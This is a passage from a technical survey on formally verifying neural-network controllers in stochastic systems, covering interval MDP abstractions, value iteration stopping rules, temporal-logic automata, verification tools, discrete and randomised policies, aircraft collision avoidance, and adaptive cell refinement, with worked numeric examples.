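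Interval iteration adds a second sequence that approaches the answer from above. States that certainly succeed keep the value 1, and states that certainly fail keep 0. All other states start at 0 in one sequence and at 1 in the other, and the true probability always lies between the two. In an abstraction with Gaussian noise, the two sequences always converge to the same value. If every cell moves to the sink with probability at least ε, whatever the adversary does, each round multiplies the largest gap between the sequences by at most 1 − ε. In the running example ε is 0.0027, so about 5,100 rounds are enough to shrink the gap to 0.000001.

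This guarantee requires ε to be positive in floating-point arithmetic, not only in exact arithmetic. A program that computes the sink's lower bound as 1 − max T(S | x) gets exactly 0 in double precision once the edge is more than about eight and a half standard deviations away. Rounding small lower bounds down to 0 is sound, but the two sequences may then converge to different values. For example, suppose state v₁ moves to itself or to v₂, each with a probability anywhere in [0, 1], and v₂ moves to the goal with probability 0.1 and to the sink with probability 0.9. The maximum probability of reaching the goal from v₁ is 0.1, and the sequence from below finds this value in two rounds. The sequence from above stays at 1 for v₁, because the adversary can preserve that value by remaining at v₁.

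Bahmani and colleagues give an example with the same values, in which the loop comes from a choice of actions. To fix the problem, they multiply the upper values by a factor α slightly below 1 in every round and stop when no upper value exceeds its corresponding lower value. With α = 0.999, the upper value of v₁ drops below 0.1 after 2,302 rounds. They prove that the procedure always stops, that the lower value it returns never exceeds the true one, and that an α close enough to 1 brings the two as close as desired. The shrunken upper value may lie below the true probability, so it can be used only to decide when to stop, not as an upper bound.

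Another way to certify an upper bound is to guess values W, with W = 1 on the goal, and apply one round of the maximising recursion. If no value rises, W is a valid upper bound, because the sequence that starts from 0 can never exceed it. For v₁ and v₂, a guess of 0.1 for both passes this test. Optimistic value iteration generates such guesses by adding a little to the current lower values. For ordinary Markov decision processes, *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) finds value iteration, including this variant, a sensible default.

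Strategy improvement stops on its own. It fixes the adversary's choices, solves the resulting ordinary model exactly, uses the new values to choose again with the greedy step, and repeats until nothing improves. This process ends because the greedy step always returns one of the ambiguity set's finitely many corners. On a model with 1,600 states, Bahmani and colleagues needed about five rounds. Each round takes longer than a round of value iteration, and the two methods had similar total running times.

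A time limit can make the finite model's two readings give different results. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that for total-reward problems, which include unbounded reachability, an adversary that makes one fixed choice per state does as well as one that chooses afresh at every visit. With a time limit, choosing afresh can help the adversary, since the best successor may depend on how many steps are left.

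### Temporal logic formulas

Safety and reach-avoid need no memory, because the present cell determines what matters next. A task such as "visit C and afterwards A, without leaving S" does need it, since a run in cell B may or may not have visited C already. The standard remedy is to translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the label of each cell the run enters and changes its own state accordingly. For this task it has four states:

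- *Waiting* is the starting state. On reading A or B the automaton stays there, and on reading C it moves to *armed*.
- In *armed*, B and C leave the state unchanged, and A moves the automaton to *done*.
- On reading the sink, it moves from *waiting* or *armed* to *failed*.
- *Done* and *failed* are permanent.

Each state of the product of the chain and the automaton is a pair (cell, automaton state). The transition from (q, s) to (q', s') has the same probability interval as the transition from q to q' if the automaton moves from s to s' on reading q', and probability 0 otherwise. The task is now a reachability problem with *done* as the goal, so the recursion and the greedy step apply unchanged.

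Cell B now appears twice. With one step left, (B, waiting) has value 0 because a run cannot visit both C and A in one step, while (B, armed) has bounds of [0.067, 0.302], the interval for moving from B to A. With two steps left, a run from (B, waiting) must go to C and then to A to satisfy the property. The second move has probability 0.157 from every point of C, so the bounds are 0.067 × 0.157 = 0.010 and 0.302 × 0.157 = 0.048. The true probability is at most 0.025. The upper bound is nearly twice that because CROWN's enclosure of B's next states is loose, and splitting B at 0 in the bound computation lowers the upper bound to 0.025.

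Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, point out that a time limit is an automaton that counts steps from 0 to K. A program seldom has to build this automaton, because K rounds of value iteration do the same counting while keeping only the latest values in memory.

Linear temporal logic can describe behaviour that never ends, such as "visit the goal infinitely often", but such formulas also have probability 0 under Gaussian noise. The formulas worth checking on these abstractions can be decided from a finite part of the run, as in the task above. Never-ending tasks make sense for systems with bounded noise that can remain in the region forever.

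For these properties, it matters a great deal whether an interval contains zero. The adversary can remove a transition with the interval [0, 0.3] by setting its probability to 0, and this can change which cells the loop can return to forever. *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains* gives an example in which a state s₀ has two outgoing transitions, each with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so s₁ is always reachable. Also allowing the endpoints 0 and 1 lowers the minimum probability of reaching s₁ to 0.

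Bahmani and colleagues call an IMDP stable if every transition has either a positive lower bound or an upper bound of 0. They show that finding the states that succeed with probability 1 or 0 in a stable model is no harder than in an ordinary Markov decision process, and that the remaining probabilities can be found by solving a reachability problem. Stable models can also be checked with nondeterministic automata, which have a choice of moves on some labels and are often much smaller than deterministic ones. Converting a nondeterministic automaton with s states into a deterministic one can produce on the order of (s!)² states, or 14,400 for s = 5. Unstable models need either this conversion or automata whose choices can be made correctly from the past alone, even against an opponent.

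Gaussian noise gives every cell a positive probability of being reached, so an exact abstraction is stable. Rounding small lower bounds to 0 to save memory makes it unstable. For never-ending tasks, this is a reason to keep tiny lower bounds, or to set a transition's whole interval to 0 only where the noise cannot reach the target.

### Tools

PRISM is a free, general-purpose probabilistic model checker with its own modelling language. It has supported interval Markov chains and interval Markov decision processes since version 4.8, released in July 2023. The current version, 4.11, came out on 9 October 2026. Most of its changes concern reward properties and the import and export of models, including PRISM's new single-file format for explicit models. These models list every state and transition, as the output of an abstraction program naturally does.

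Storm is a model checker built for speed, with a Python interface. It reached version 1.13.0 on 16 May 2026. A tutorial by Volk (2026) and four co-authors covers interval Markov decision processes and shows how to write simple algorithms on top of Storm's data structures. Storm's March 2026 notebook on these processes describes support for imprecise probabilities as still in active development, so users should first test it on a small chain with known bounds.

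Two programs come from research on abstractions. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents a Julia package by Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, who wrote it because existing tools left most of the available hardware idle. The package runs the greedy step, under the name O-maximisation, in parallel on many processor cores or on an Nvidia graphics card, and handles reachability and discounted rewards. It accepts dense and sparse tables of intervals, but the user has to supply them. IMPaCT, written in C++, also runs in parallel and constructs the intervals itself before it computes safety, reachability or reach-avoid bounds.

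The fifth, bmdp-tool, is a smaller C++ program from Lahijanian's research group. It takes a finished table of intervals and uses value iteration to compute reachability bounds and the best strategy.

For a fixed number of steps, all five do nearly the same calculation, so the choice depends on the size of the model and the form of the input. Without a time limit, the stopping rule matters more. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that both PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl used a rule without guarantees. Their prototype returns results with guaranteed precision and solves models with a million states in under a minute. It assumes that the set of possible successors is known and only their probabilities are uncertain. For intervals, this is equivalent to stability. An abstraction with lower bounds rounded down to zero doesn't satisfy this assumption, but Meggendorfer and colleagues also offer a guaranteed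 method for some of these cases.

For formulas that need an automaton, Storm lists linear temporal logic among its supported properties, though not every property works with every kind of model. A user of IntervalMDP.jl can build the product of the chain and the automaton by hand and pass it to the tool as a larger table of intervals. For the running example with the automaton above, this table has six rows: (A, waiting), (B, waiting), (B, armed), (C, armed), *done* and *failed*.

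## Controllers that choose among discrete actions

Many controllers trained by reinforcement learning output one score for each action, such as "push left" or "push right", instead of a control value. The loop executes the action with the highest score. If one action has the highest score everywhere in a cell, the control is constant there and the steps described so far apply unchanged. If the boundary between two actions crosses the cell, f jumps at the boundary, and a single enclosure of the next states has to span the jump, however small the cell is. It is better to find out which actions are possible in each cell and bound the next states for each action separately.

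Suppose the running example can only apply u = −0.5 (left) or u = 0.5 (right), with the same region, cells and noise as before. The score for left is p = ReLU(x) and the score for right is 0.5m + 0.1, with m = ReLU(−x). The loop moves left where the difference

d(x) = p − 0.5m − 0.1

is positive, which is the case for x above 0.1.

### Which actions are possible in a cell

The difference of two scores is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so bound propagation can bound it directly, which lets shared terms cancel. In the example, CROWN gives the following ranges for d:

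- On cell A, d lies in [−0.85, −0.35], so the loop always moves right.
- On cell B, d lies in [−0.35, 0.4], so both actions are possible.
- On cell C, d lies in [0.4, 1.4], so the loop always moves left.

With more than two actions, a verifier can rule out any action that another action outscores throughout the cell. Nine actions have 36 pairs to compare. This test is sound, but it can keep an action that the controller never chooses. If three actions score x, −x and −0.1, the third never has the highest score, but neither of the others outscores it on the whole of [−1, 1]. Splitting the interval at 0 lets the test rule out the third action, because the first outscores it on [0, 1] and the second outscores it on [−1, 0].

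*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Bacci and Parker, uses a single test per action instead. An extra "action layer" on top of the network returns a negative number wherever the network picks action a and a positive number wherever it picks another. The largest of the differences between the rivals' scores and the score of a has this property. Branch and bound then sorts the states of a cell:

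1. Compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the action layer's output over the box.
2. If the upper bound is negative, the network always picks a in this box. If the lower bound is positive, it never does.
3. Otherwise cut the box in half along its longest side and repeat for both halves.

On cell B, the first cut is at 0, and the controller always moves right on the left half. After three more cuts, the only undecided piece is [0.0625, 0.125]. Halving never places a cut at 0.1, so one undecided piece always remains and the procedure needs a precision limit. Bacci and Parker mention such a limit, but their pseudocode omits it and would run forever on this example. The pseudocode also does not specify what to do with boxes still undecided at the limit. The sound choice is to allow every action that the bounds have not ruled out.

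### Undecided cells as choices

Cell B can remain a single state of the finite model, with one row of transition intervals for each possible action. The choice among these rows is nondeterministic, meaning that the model assigns no probabilities to it. It represents the missing information about where in B the loop's state is.

With a precision limit of 0.0625, right is possible on [−0.5, 0.125] and left on [0.0625, 0.5]. The noise-free next states lie in [0, 0.625] for right and in [−0.4375, 0] for left. Under the Gaussian noise of the example, the loop leaves the region in one step with probability at most 0.040 after right and at most 0.017 after left. The true maximum is 0.036 and occurs just below x = 0.1. If the abstraction recorded only that both actions are possible somewhere in B, it would have to apply each one to the whole cell. The noise-free next states would then reach as far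 as −1 and 1, and the bound on the probability of leaving would be 0.159.

This model has the form of an IMDP, but the network has already fixed the action at every point. A valid lower bound on safety must therefore use the worst row and the worst distribution, and an upper bound must use the best row and the best distribution. Software for controller design normally takes the best row for the lower bound too. In the example, it would return 1 − 0.017 = 0.983 as the one-step lower bound for B, although the true probability just below x = 0.1 is 0.964.

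### Randomness from failing actions

In Bacci and Parker's 2020 method, MOSAIC, the equations of motion are deterministic, and the randomness comes from faults in executing the chosen action rather than from Gaussian noise. A fault model lists the sequences of actions that may result from each command, with their probabilities. For example, an action may fail to execute with probability p, which leaves the state unchanged. A "sticky" action executes twice with probability p and once otherwise. Each state therefore has finitely many successors. Their probabilities are known and only their positions are uncertain, so the abstraction needs no integral.

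MOSAIC also has no fixed grid. Its abstract states are boxes, and it builds them forwards from the boxes of possible starting states:

1. Split the box into pieces on which the network picks a single action. Each piece becomes one choice in a Markov decision process (MDP), the ordinary kind with exact probabilities.
2. For each piece and each outcome in the fault model, enclose the next states in a new box with interval arithmetic. The transition to that box has the probability of the outcome.
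3. Repeat for the new boxes, up to the time horizon. Stop early at any box that touches a failure state, and count it as a failure.
4. Use PRISM to compute the highest probability of failure over all choices.

The result is an upper bound on the true failure probability for every starting state in a box. The proof follows the real loop through the MDP, always taking the choice whose piece contains the current state. The bound still holds if each undecided piece gets one choice for each remaining action, since the real action is among them. Bacci and Parker describe the interval step as mapping the corners of a box, which is enough only if the update is monotone in each variable. For example, the sine in a pendulum's equations can peak inside an interval, and the enclosure has to include that peak.

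The method gives no lower bounds on the probability of failure. Taking the lowest probability over all choices would not give valid ones, because the method counts a box as failed if it contains even one failure state.

If the bound for a starting box is too high, MOSAIC splits the box and rebuilds the part of the MDP that starts from it. It keeps a spatial index of the boxes visited so far, so it analyses the network only in new areas.

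The experiments used sticky actions with p = 0.2 and networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The two tasks were balancing a pendulum, which has two state variables, and balancing a pole on a moving cart, which has four. The pendulum MDP had about 160,000 states, rising to about 225,000 after 50 refinement steps, and the analysis took roughly 50 minutes on a four-core computer. The cart and pole MDP had up to 75,000 states, and the analysis took 30 minutes. A large part of the pendulum's starting region has a failure bound of exactly 0, which would be impossible under Gaussian noise, and refinement enlarged that part.

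Both analyses stop at seven steps because they ran out of time on longer horizons. A step lasts 0.02 seconds in the standard version of the cart task, so the guarantee covers 0.14 seconds. Under sticky actions, every piece of every box produces at least two successors, one for each outcome, so the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues kept a partition of the whole state space, which let them cover 40 steps of one second each. Their networks replace a large table of advisories and need about a thousandth of its storage. The state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are within 500 feet of each other horizontally, and the previous advisory. The nine advisories range from "clear of conflict" to "strengthen climb to at least 2,500 feet per minute".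 Each previous advisory has its own network, with four inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. A near mid-air collision occurs when the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Both aircraft accelerate randomly. The other aircraft accelerates by −g/8, 0 or g/8 with equal probability. The aircraft under control follows its previous advisory, to represent a delayed response. If that advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, the aircraft accelerates upwards by g/3 with probability 0.5 or g/2 with probability 0.3, and downwards by g/3 with probability 0.2. Each aircraft has three possible accelerations, so each step has nine possible outcomes.

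For each cell, the verifier ReluVal determines the set of advisories that the network may give. The recursion assumes the worst advisory in that set and assigns each outcome's whole probability to the worst cell that the outcome could reach. Suppose that, under the worst advisory, an outcome with probability 0.7 may land in cells whose current collision bounds are 0.02 and 0.05, and the worst cells for three other outcomes, each with probability 0.1, have bounds of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.01. The new bound is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.1 × (0.40 + 0.10 + 0.01) = 0.086.

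Converting these outcomes into transition intervals would lose precision. If one outcome with probability 0.5 may lead to cell 1 or 2, and another with probability 0.5 to cell 3 or 4, every cell gets the interval [0, 0.5]. An adversary restricted only by the intervals could put all the probability on cells 1 and 2, although their total probability in the real system is always 0.5.

Katz and colleagues partitioned the space by starting with one cell that covered all of it and splitting every cell with more than one possible advisory, down to a minimum size. They first evaluated the network at each cell's corners. If two corners gave different advisories, the program split the cell without calling the verifier, and only along dimensions in which neighbouring corners disagreed. Partitioning the full model this way took 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 seconds when every dimension was split each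 time and an estimated 16,000 seconds for a uniform grid of minimum-size cells.

On a simplified version of the problem in which the other aircraft always descends at 90 feet per second, the partition by advisory still gave a collision bound of 1 for encounters that begin 40 seconds out. Katz and colleagues therefore also split cells during the recursion. One rule splits a cell if, for some outcome, the bounds of the cells it may reach differ by more than a threshold. Another splits a cell if its possible advisories lead to bounds that differ by more than a threshold.

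| Splitting during the recursion | Cells | Time in seconds | Bound on collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| By landing cells, threshold 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| By landing cells, threshold 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| By landing cells, threshold 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| By landing cells and advisories, both 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

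Nearly all of the improvement came from the landing cells. Splitting by advisory as well took four times as long and lowered the bound only from 0.0305 to 0.0268, probably because the initial partition had already separated most advisories. A uniform grid at the finest resolution would have had 236 million cells.

For the full model, the largest bound at 40 seconds is 0.0605, which took about ten days to compute on nine processor cores. It occurs where both aircraft are descending fast and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below. For two aircraft in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Estimates from 1,000 simulations per starting point follow the same pattern and are somewhat lower. The guarantee holds for a deliberately pessimistic model, in which the aircraft moves against its advisory in a fifth of all steps after an alert. The analysis also exposed an error in the bounds used to generate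 the networks' policy, which the researchers thought they might otherwise have missed.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2019) used a non-probabilistic method that enumerates every way an encounter could end if the aircraft's accelerations stay within limits. When Julian widened the limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe.

### Policies that randomise

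Some policies draw their action at random, which helps against opponents who could learn a fixed pattern, or when the controller sees only part of the state. The network's scores z₁, …, z_k then pass through the softmax function, which gives action j the probability

π_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_k)).

The policy's action probabilities change from state to state, so a box of states has a probability interval for each action. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses these as the transition intervals of an IMDP. The equations of motion are again deterministic, so the policy is the only source of randomness.

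A mixed-integer linear program bounds each score exactly, using a binary variable to select the linear piece of each ReLU. The upper bound on the probability of action j then combines the upper bound on its score with the lower bounds on all the other actions' scores.

If the controller of the running example randomises in this way, the scores on cell B lie in [0, 0.5] for left and [0.1, 0.35] for right. The probability of left is then at most 1/(1 + exp(0.1 − 0.5)) = 0.599 and at least 1/(1 + exp(0.35 − 0)) = 0.413. The printed formula uses 1 minus the lower bound on the other action's score instead of the lower bound itself, which would give an "upper" bound of 0.401, below the lowest true value. Because π_j depends only on score differences, one can also bound the differences directly, which is tighter when the scores share terms.

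The printed correctness proof also has a gap, because it lets the adversary pick the upper end of every interval. In the example, the upper ends are 0.599 for left and 0.587 for right, which sum to more than 1. Letting the adversary pick the policy's true probabilities at the present state fixes the proof.

Wide intervals are of little use, so the method splits each box until no action's probability interval is wider than a threshold φ. It first samples 1,000 points in the box, and if an action's sampled probabilities differ by more than φ, it splits the box without solving an integer program. It places the cut where it best separates points with a high probability of an action from points with a low one. The method can use octagons instead of boxes, which also limit sums and differences of two variables, or general templates, whose faces follow any fixed list of directions.

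An optional step merges a new shape into an earlier one that contains it. This reduces the number of states in the model, but the model then follows the larger shape, which may reach states the smaller one cannot.

| Task and horizon | Shape | Merging | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, 20 steps, φ = 0.1 | boxes | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| | boxes | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| | octagons | yes | 0 | 33 |
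| Cruise control, 7 steps, φ = 0.33 | boxes | yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| | octagons | yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| | boxes | no | 0.040 | 176 |
| | octagons | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum, 6 steps, φ = 0.5 | boxes | yes | 0.057 | 71 |
| | boxes | no | 0.057 | 69 |

The bouncing ball with the larger of two starting regions is perfectly safe, as the analysis with octagons proves, so the bound of 0.63 comes entirely from the abstraction. General templates did worse than octagons on cruise control, with a bound of 0.47 when merging. Raising φ from 0.33 to 0.5 increased the bound for merged boxes on that task from 0.084 to 0.62. The horizons are about the longest that fitted into a three-hour limit, and building the model took most of the time. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) presents a method that avoids the integer programs and works with any network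 architecture, as long as the policy has no memory.

### Combining sources of randomness

The source of the randomness determines which numbers the finite model can treat as exact:

| Source of randomness | Probabilities in the finite model | What the worst case ranges over |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise in the motion | intervals from an integral over each target | distributions within the intervals, and actions in undecided cells |
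| Finitely many accelerations or faults | exact | where each outcome lands, and actions in undecided cells |
| The policy's own random choice | intervals from the scores | probabilities within the intervals, and where each action leads |

A loop can have several sources of randomness at once. If Gaussian noise is added to the example with the randomising controller, the probability of moving from B to A is an average of the probabilities after left and after right, weighted by how likely the controller is to choose each. Left leads to A with probability at most 0.683 and right with probability at most 0.157. The upper bound uses the largest possible weight on left, 0.599, which gives 0.599 × 0.683 + 0.401 × 0.157 = 0.472. The true maximum is 0.374, at x = −0.5. The bound is loose because the controller is most likely to choose left at one end of the cell, but left is most likely to lead to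 A from the other end. Using narrower cells reduces this error, as does bounding the weighted average as a single function of x.

### Later work

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates step-wise methods, which check single decisions, from multi-step methods, which follow the closed loop. Finding the action set of a cell is a step-wise problem, and tools for such problems have improved a great deal. In the survey's comparison on reinforcement learning tasks, bound propagation consistently outperforms exact solvers as the number of queries grows. Multi-step verification still has no standard benchmarks, so the figures in this section come from different tasks, horizons and computers and cannot be used to rank the methods.

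The survey also covers methods that compute the region of states in which a network's output meets a given condition. On a collision avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. PREMAP, which uses linear bounds, covered 90.8 per cent of the region in 12.8 seconds without including any wrong states. Its result could serve directly as an abstraction's action sets, with the uncovered states treated as undecided. Sampling methods finished in under a second but included a small share of wrong states, which would make the abstraction unsound.

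*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a discrete model can rarely represent the environment faithfully. This is a fair criticism of models that replace each cell with one typical point. The abstractions described here only have to enclose the behaviour of the equations, so it is the equations and the outcome probabilities that must represent the environment faithfully.

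These abstractions cannot yet handle policies with memory. A recurrent network carries a hidden state from step to step, so the same position can lead to different actions, and the cells would have to divide the hidden state as well. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state. Splitting each of 32 hidden values into two intervals would give more than four billion cells.

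## Splitting the cells that leave the answer undecided

The first grid usually leaves some cells undecided, whether the controller outputs a control value or picks from a list of actions. Halving every cell along every axis narrows the bounds, but with n state variables it multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ. Adaptive refinement instead splits only the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty.

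### The refinement loop

The program starts with a coarse grid and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the final bounds with robust value iteration and compare them with the required probability. A cell satisfies the requirement if its lower bound reaches the threshold and violates it if its upper bound is below the threshold. Any other cell is undecided.
2. Give each cell a score that estimates how much uncertainty it causes.
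3. Split the cells with the highest scores into two boxes each.
4. Recompute the transition intervals that involve the new cells.
5. Stop when the undecided part of the region is small enough, or when time or memory runs out.

Jackson and colleagues sort the starting states into the same three classes.

Step 4 takes much less work than building a new abstraction, because the program can store the enclosures of the unsplit cells and run bound propagation only on the new ones. If it splits 100 of 10,000 cells in half, it needs new rows for the 200 halves and 200 new entries in each of the 9,900 old rows. That is about 4 million of the table's 102 million intervals, or 4 per cent. Value iteration has to run again from the start, since any of its values may have changed.

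### Which split helps in the running example

Suppose the loop must stay in the region for two steps with probability at least 0.98. The table gives the bounds for the original cells and after two different splits.

| Grid | Cell | Lower bound | Upper bound | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A = [−1.5, −0.5] | 0.889 | 0.990 | undecided |
| | B = [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.969 | 0.994 | undecided |
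| | C = [0.5, 1.5] | 0.982 | 0.994 | satisfies |
| B split at 0 | [−0.5, 0] | 0.970 | 0.994 | undecided |
| | [0, 0.5] | 0.983 | 0.994 | satisfies |
| A split at −1 | [−1.5, −1] | 0.906 | 0.971 | violates |
| | [−1, −0.5] | 0.957 | 0.989 | undecided |
| | B, unsplit | 0.9798 | 0.994 | undecided |

Splitting B at 0 raises the lower bound on the right half from 0.969 to 0.983, because every noise-free next state from there is 0. The bound on the left half hardly changes, because the worst point there is still x = −0.5 and the recursion still treats every arrival in A as an arrival at x = −1.5.

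Splitting A instead reduces that pessimism, raising the lower bound on the whole of B to 0.9798, just short of the threshold. It also shows that the left half of A violates the requirement. When both cells are split, the two halves of B have lower bounds of 0.9807 and 0.989, so both satisfy the requirement.

No amount of splitting will decide every cell, because the true two-step probability falls below 0.98 at about x = −0.71, and any cell with that point in its interior contains both states that satisfy the requirement and states that violate it. A sensible stopping rule is therefore based on the volume of the undecided cells rather than their number. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* stops splitting when the undecided cells make up less than a chosen fraction of the region.

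### Scoring the cells

Adams and colleagues score a cell q by multiplying the gap between its final bounds by the total width of the transition intervals that lead into it:

score(q) = (upper bound of q − lower bound of q) × Σ (P_up(q', a, q) − P_low(q', a, q)),

where the sum runs over all cells q' and all actions a. The first factor measures how uncertain the outcome is from q. The second measures how much freedom the adversary has in sending the chain there. A cell with a wide gap does little harm elsewhere if the probability of entering it is known precisely.

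The printed formula has the two bounds in the first factor the wrong way round, which makes every score zero or negative. Picking the highest scores would then select the cells with the least uncertainty. With the sign corrected, the original grid of the running example gives:

| Cell | Gap | Width of incoming intervals | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.100 | 0.558 | 0.056 |
| B | 0.025 | 0.380 | 0.010 |
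| C | 0.012 | 0.296 | 0.004 |

The rule splits A first, which is the better choice here. In the next round the highest score, 0.015, belongs to [−1.5, −1]. This cell already violates the requirement, but the score takes no account of the threshold. Cutting it at −1.25 raises the lower bound on B to 0.981, which settles B. This works because the loop can move from B into [−1.5, −1], and the recursion now distinguishes arrivals near −1 from arrivals near −1.5. A program that split only undecided cells would not make this cut.

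The sum over actions is a weaker part of the formula. When the abstraction is used to choose among several controllers, the sum also includes transitions under actions that the final strategy never takes.

The score also looks only one step back. Dutreix and Coogan, whose 2018 measure it resembles, follow longer paths in *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*. Their method takes the two chains that the worst and the best adversary produce, follows the paths that start in each undecided cell, and adds to the score of each cell a path reaches. The amount added estimates how much the undecided cell's bounds would narrow if refinement revealed the exact probability of success from the reached cell. A path ends when its probability becomes negligible, or when it reaches cells from which success or failure is already certain. Cells that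 the loop rarely visits from undecided cells therefore get low scores, however wide their own gaps are.

The method also handles requirements over infinite time. For these, it gives extra weight to cells with transitions that the adversary can switch off, if the loop might otherwise stay in a group of cells forever. The path-based version reached smaller undecided volumes before the number of cells became prohibitive than an earlier version that split every undecided cell.

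### Choosing the direction of the cut

Each new piece must be a box in the whitened coordinates so that the product formula still applies. A split therefore halves the cell along one axis, which remains to be chosen.

Adams and colleagues choose where to split a cell by measuring how much the linear bounds from CROWN stretch its edges. For each edge, they apply the matrices A_L and A_U to the two endpoints and divide the distance between the results by the length of the edge. They then cut across the edge with the largest ratio over both matrices and all actions, which is meant to shrink the convex hull that encloses the next states. The formula in their appendix returns the coordinate in which the endpoints agree, but it is clear from the text that it should return the one in which they differ.

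An edge parallel to axis l is a multiple of the l-th unit vector, so its ratio is the length of column l of the matrix, however long the edge is. The rule can therefore keep splitting the same axis. In the linear loop z' = (0.9z₁, 0.8z₂) + v, written in whitened coordinates, the ratios are 0.9 and 0.8 in every cell, so the rule always cuts across z₁. If a cell starts one noise standard deviation wide in both directions, then after ten rounds its pieces are 0.001 wide along z₁ but still 1 wide along z₂, and the noise-free next states from each piece still spread over 0.8 standard deviations. A ReLU network behaves the same way once the cells are small enough to lie within one of its linear pieces.

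Comparing the lengths of the stretched edges instead of the ratios avoids the problem. For this loop, the lengths start at 0.9 and 0.8. After a cut across z₁ they are 0.45 and 0.8, so the next cut is across z₂. The simplest common rule, which *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* also describes, halves the longest side of the cell. It never produces slivers, but it ignores the dynamics and may halve a side along which the next state hardly changes.

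### Three neural network models

In 2022, Adams and colleagues tested the whole loop on three neural network dynamic models, with a strategy that chooses among several controllers. The experiments ran on a laptop processor with 16 GB of memory. The paper numbers the systems differently in its parameter list than in its text, but readers can match them by their dimensions.

| | Two-dimensional system | Three-dimensional car | Five-dimensional system |
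|---|---|---|---|
| Network (hidden layers × neurons) | 3 × 20 | 4 × 50 | 5 × 100 |
| Actions | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Variance of the noise | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Final number of cells | 1,500 | about 10,000 | about 15,000 |
| Time | 65 seconds | 36 minutes | about 2 hours |
| Average cell side, in noise standard deviations | 0.23 | 0.58 | 1.0 |

The last row is calculated from the size of each region, the noise and the number of cells, treating every cell as a cube. It helps explain why 15,000 cells were enough in five dimensions. Three of the five coordinates range only from −0.4 to 0.4, less than four standard deviations of the noise. If the noise were ten times smaller, keeping the same cell size relative to the noise would take 100,000 times as many cells.

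The car has to overtake a stationary obstacle and reach a target area. Refinement left the cells coarse where the outcome was clear and split them mainly in critical places, such as the corners of the obstacle. A uniform grid as fine as the smallest of these cells would have had about five times as many cells. Adams and colleagues do not report how wide the bounds would be on a uniform grid of 10,000 cells, so the comparison shows that refinement saves cells at a given resolution but does not directly show that it saves them for bounds of a given width.

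The two-dimensional task was to visit two target areas in any order while avoiding obstacles. In the five-dimensional task, much of the region ended up with a probability of success close to 1 or 0. Building the abstractions took 1.5 of the 2 hours.

Some cells of the car problem changed from "violates" to "satisfies" during refinement. This would be impossible for a fixed loop, where an upper bound below the threshold is final. In controller design, the upper bound applies only to the strategy the program has currently selected, so a "violates" label is provisional. Better lower bounds can reveal a strategy with a higher probability of success.

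### When splitting does not help

A split rule that targets the relaxation error, the excess width of the network's bounds, wastes cells if the gap has another cause. In cell B, for example, CROWN's enclosure of the next states is twice as wide as the true range, but removing that excess leaves B's lower bound at 0.969 because the worst case occurs at an actual state, x = −0.5.

Subdividing an undecided cell only within the bound computation adds no states and can show why the cell is undecided before it is split. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) subdivides cells this way into smaller boxes, called voxels, and merges their transition intervals by taking the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound. The computation time grows with the number of voxels. If the cell's final bounds narrow considerably, relaxation error was the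 cause and the cell can stay whole. Otherwise, the cell needs to be split into separate states, or the problem lies in the cells it leads to.

Splitting can make the bounds worse. Take a cell whose noise-free next states fill [−0.25, 0.25], and let the task be to reach [−0.5, 0.5] in one step under the noise of the running example. If the goal is one cell, the transition interval is [0.625, 0.683]. Cutting the goal at 0 gives each half the interval [0.242, 0.383]. The upper bound is reached at a mean of −0.25 for the left half and 0.25 for the right half. The adversary can use both at once, which widens the bounds on reaching the goal to [0.483, 0.766]. Halving the source cell as well gives [0.583, 0.724], which is still wider than before any split.

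This contradicts the statement by Adams and colleagues that the error decreases monotonically as the cells shrink. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* gives the same reason why the undecided volume need not fall in every round, and Gracia and Lahijanian also note that refinement does not always tighten the bounds. The simplest remedy is to keep whichever of the old and new bounds is tighter. For a fixed loop, this is valid because a bound that holds for every point of the parent cell also holds for every point of its halves. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) address the cause by adding bounds for unions of cells. In this example, a bound for the two halves of the goal together would restore [0.625, 0.683].

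Adaptive splitting also breaks up the regular grid. Models that store separate intervals for each coordinate require every cell to combine one slice per axis. Splitting a single cell of a 100 by 100 grid therefore means cutting its whole row or column, which adds 100 cells instead of 1.

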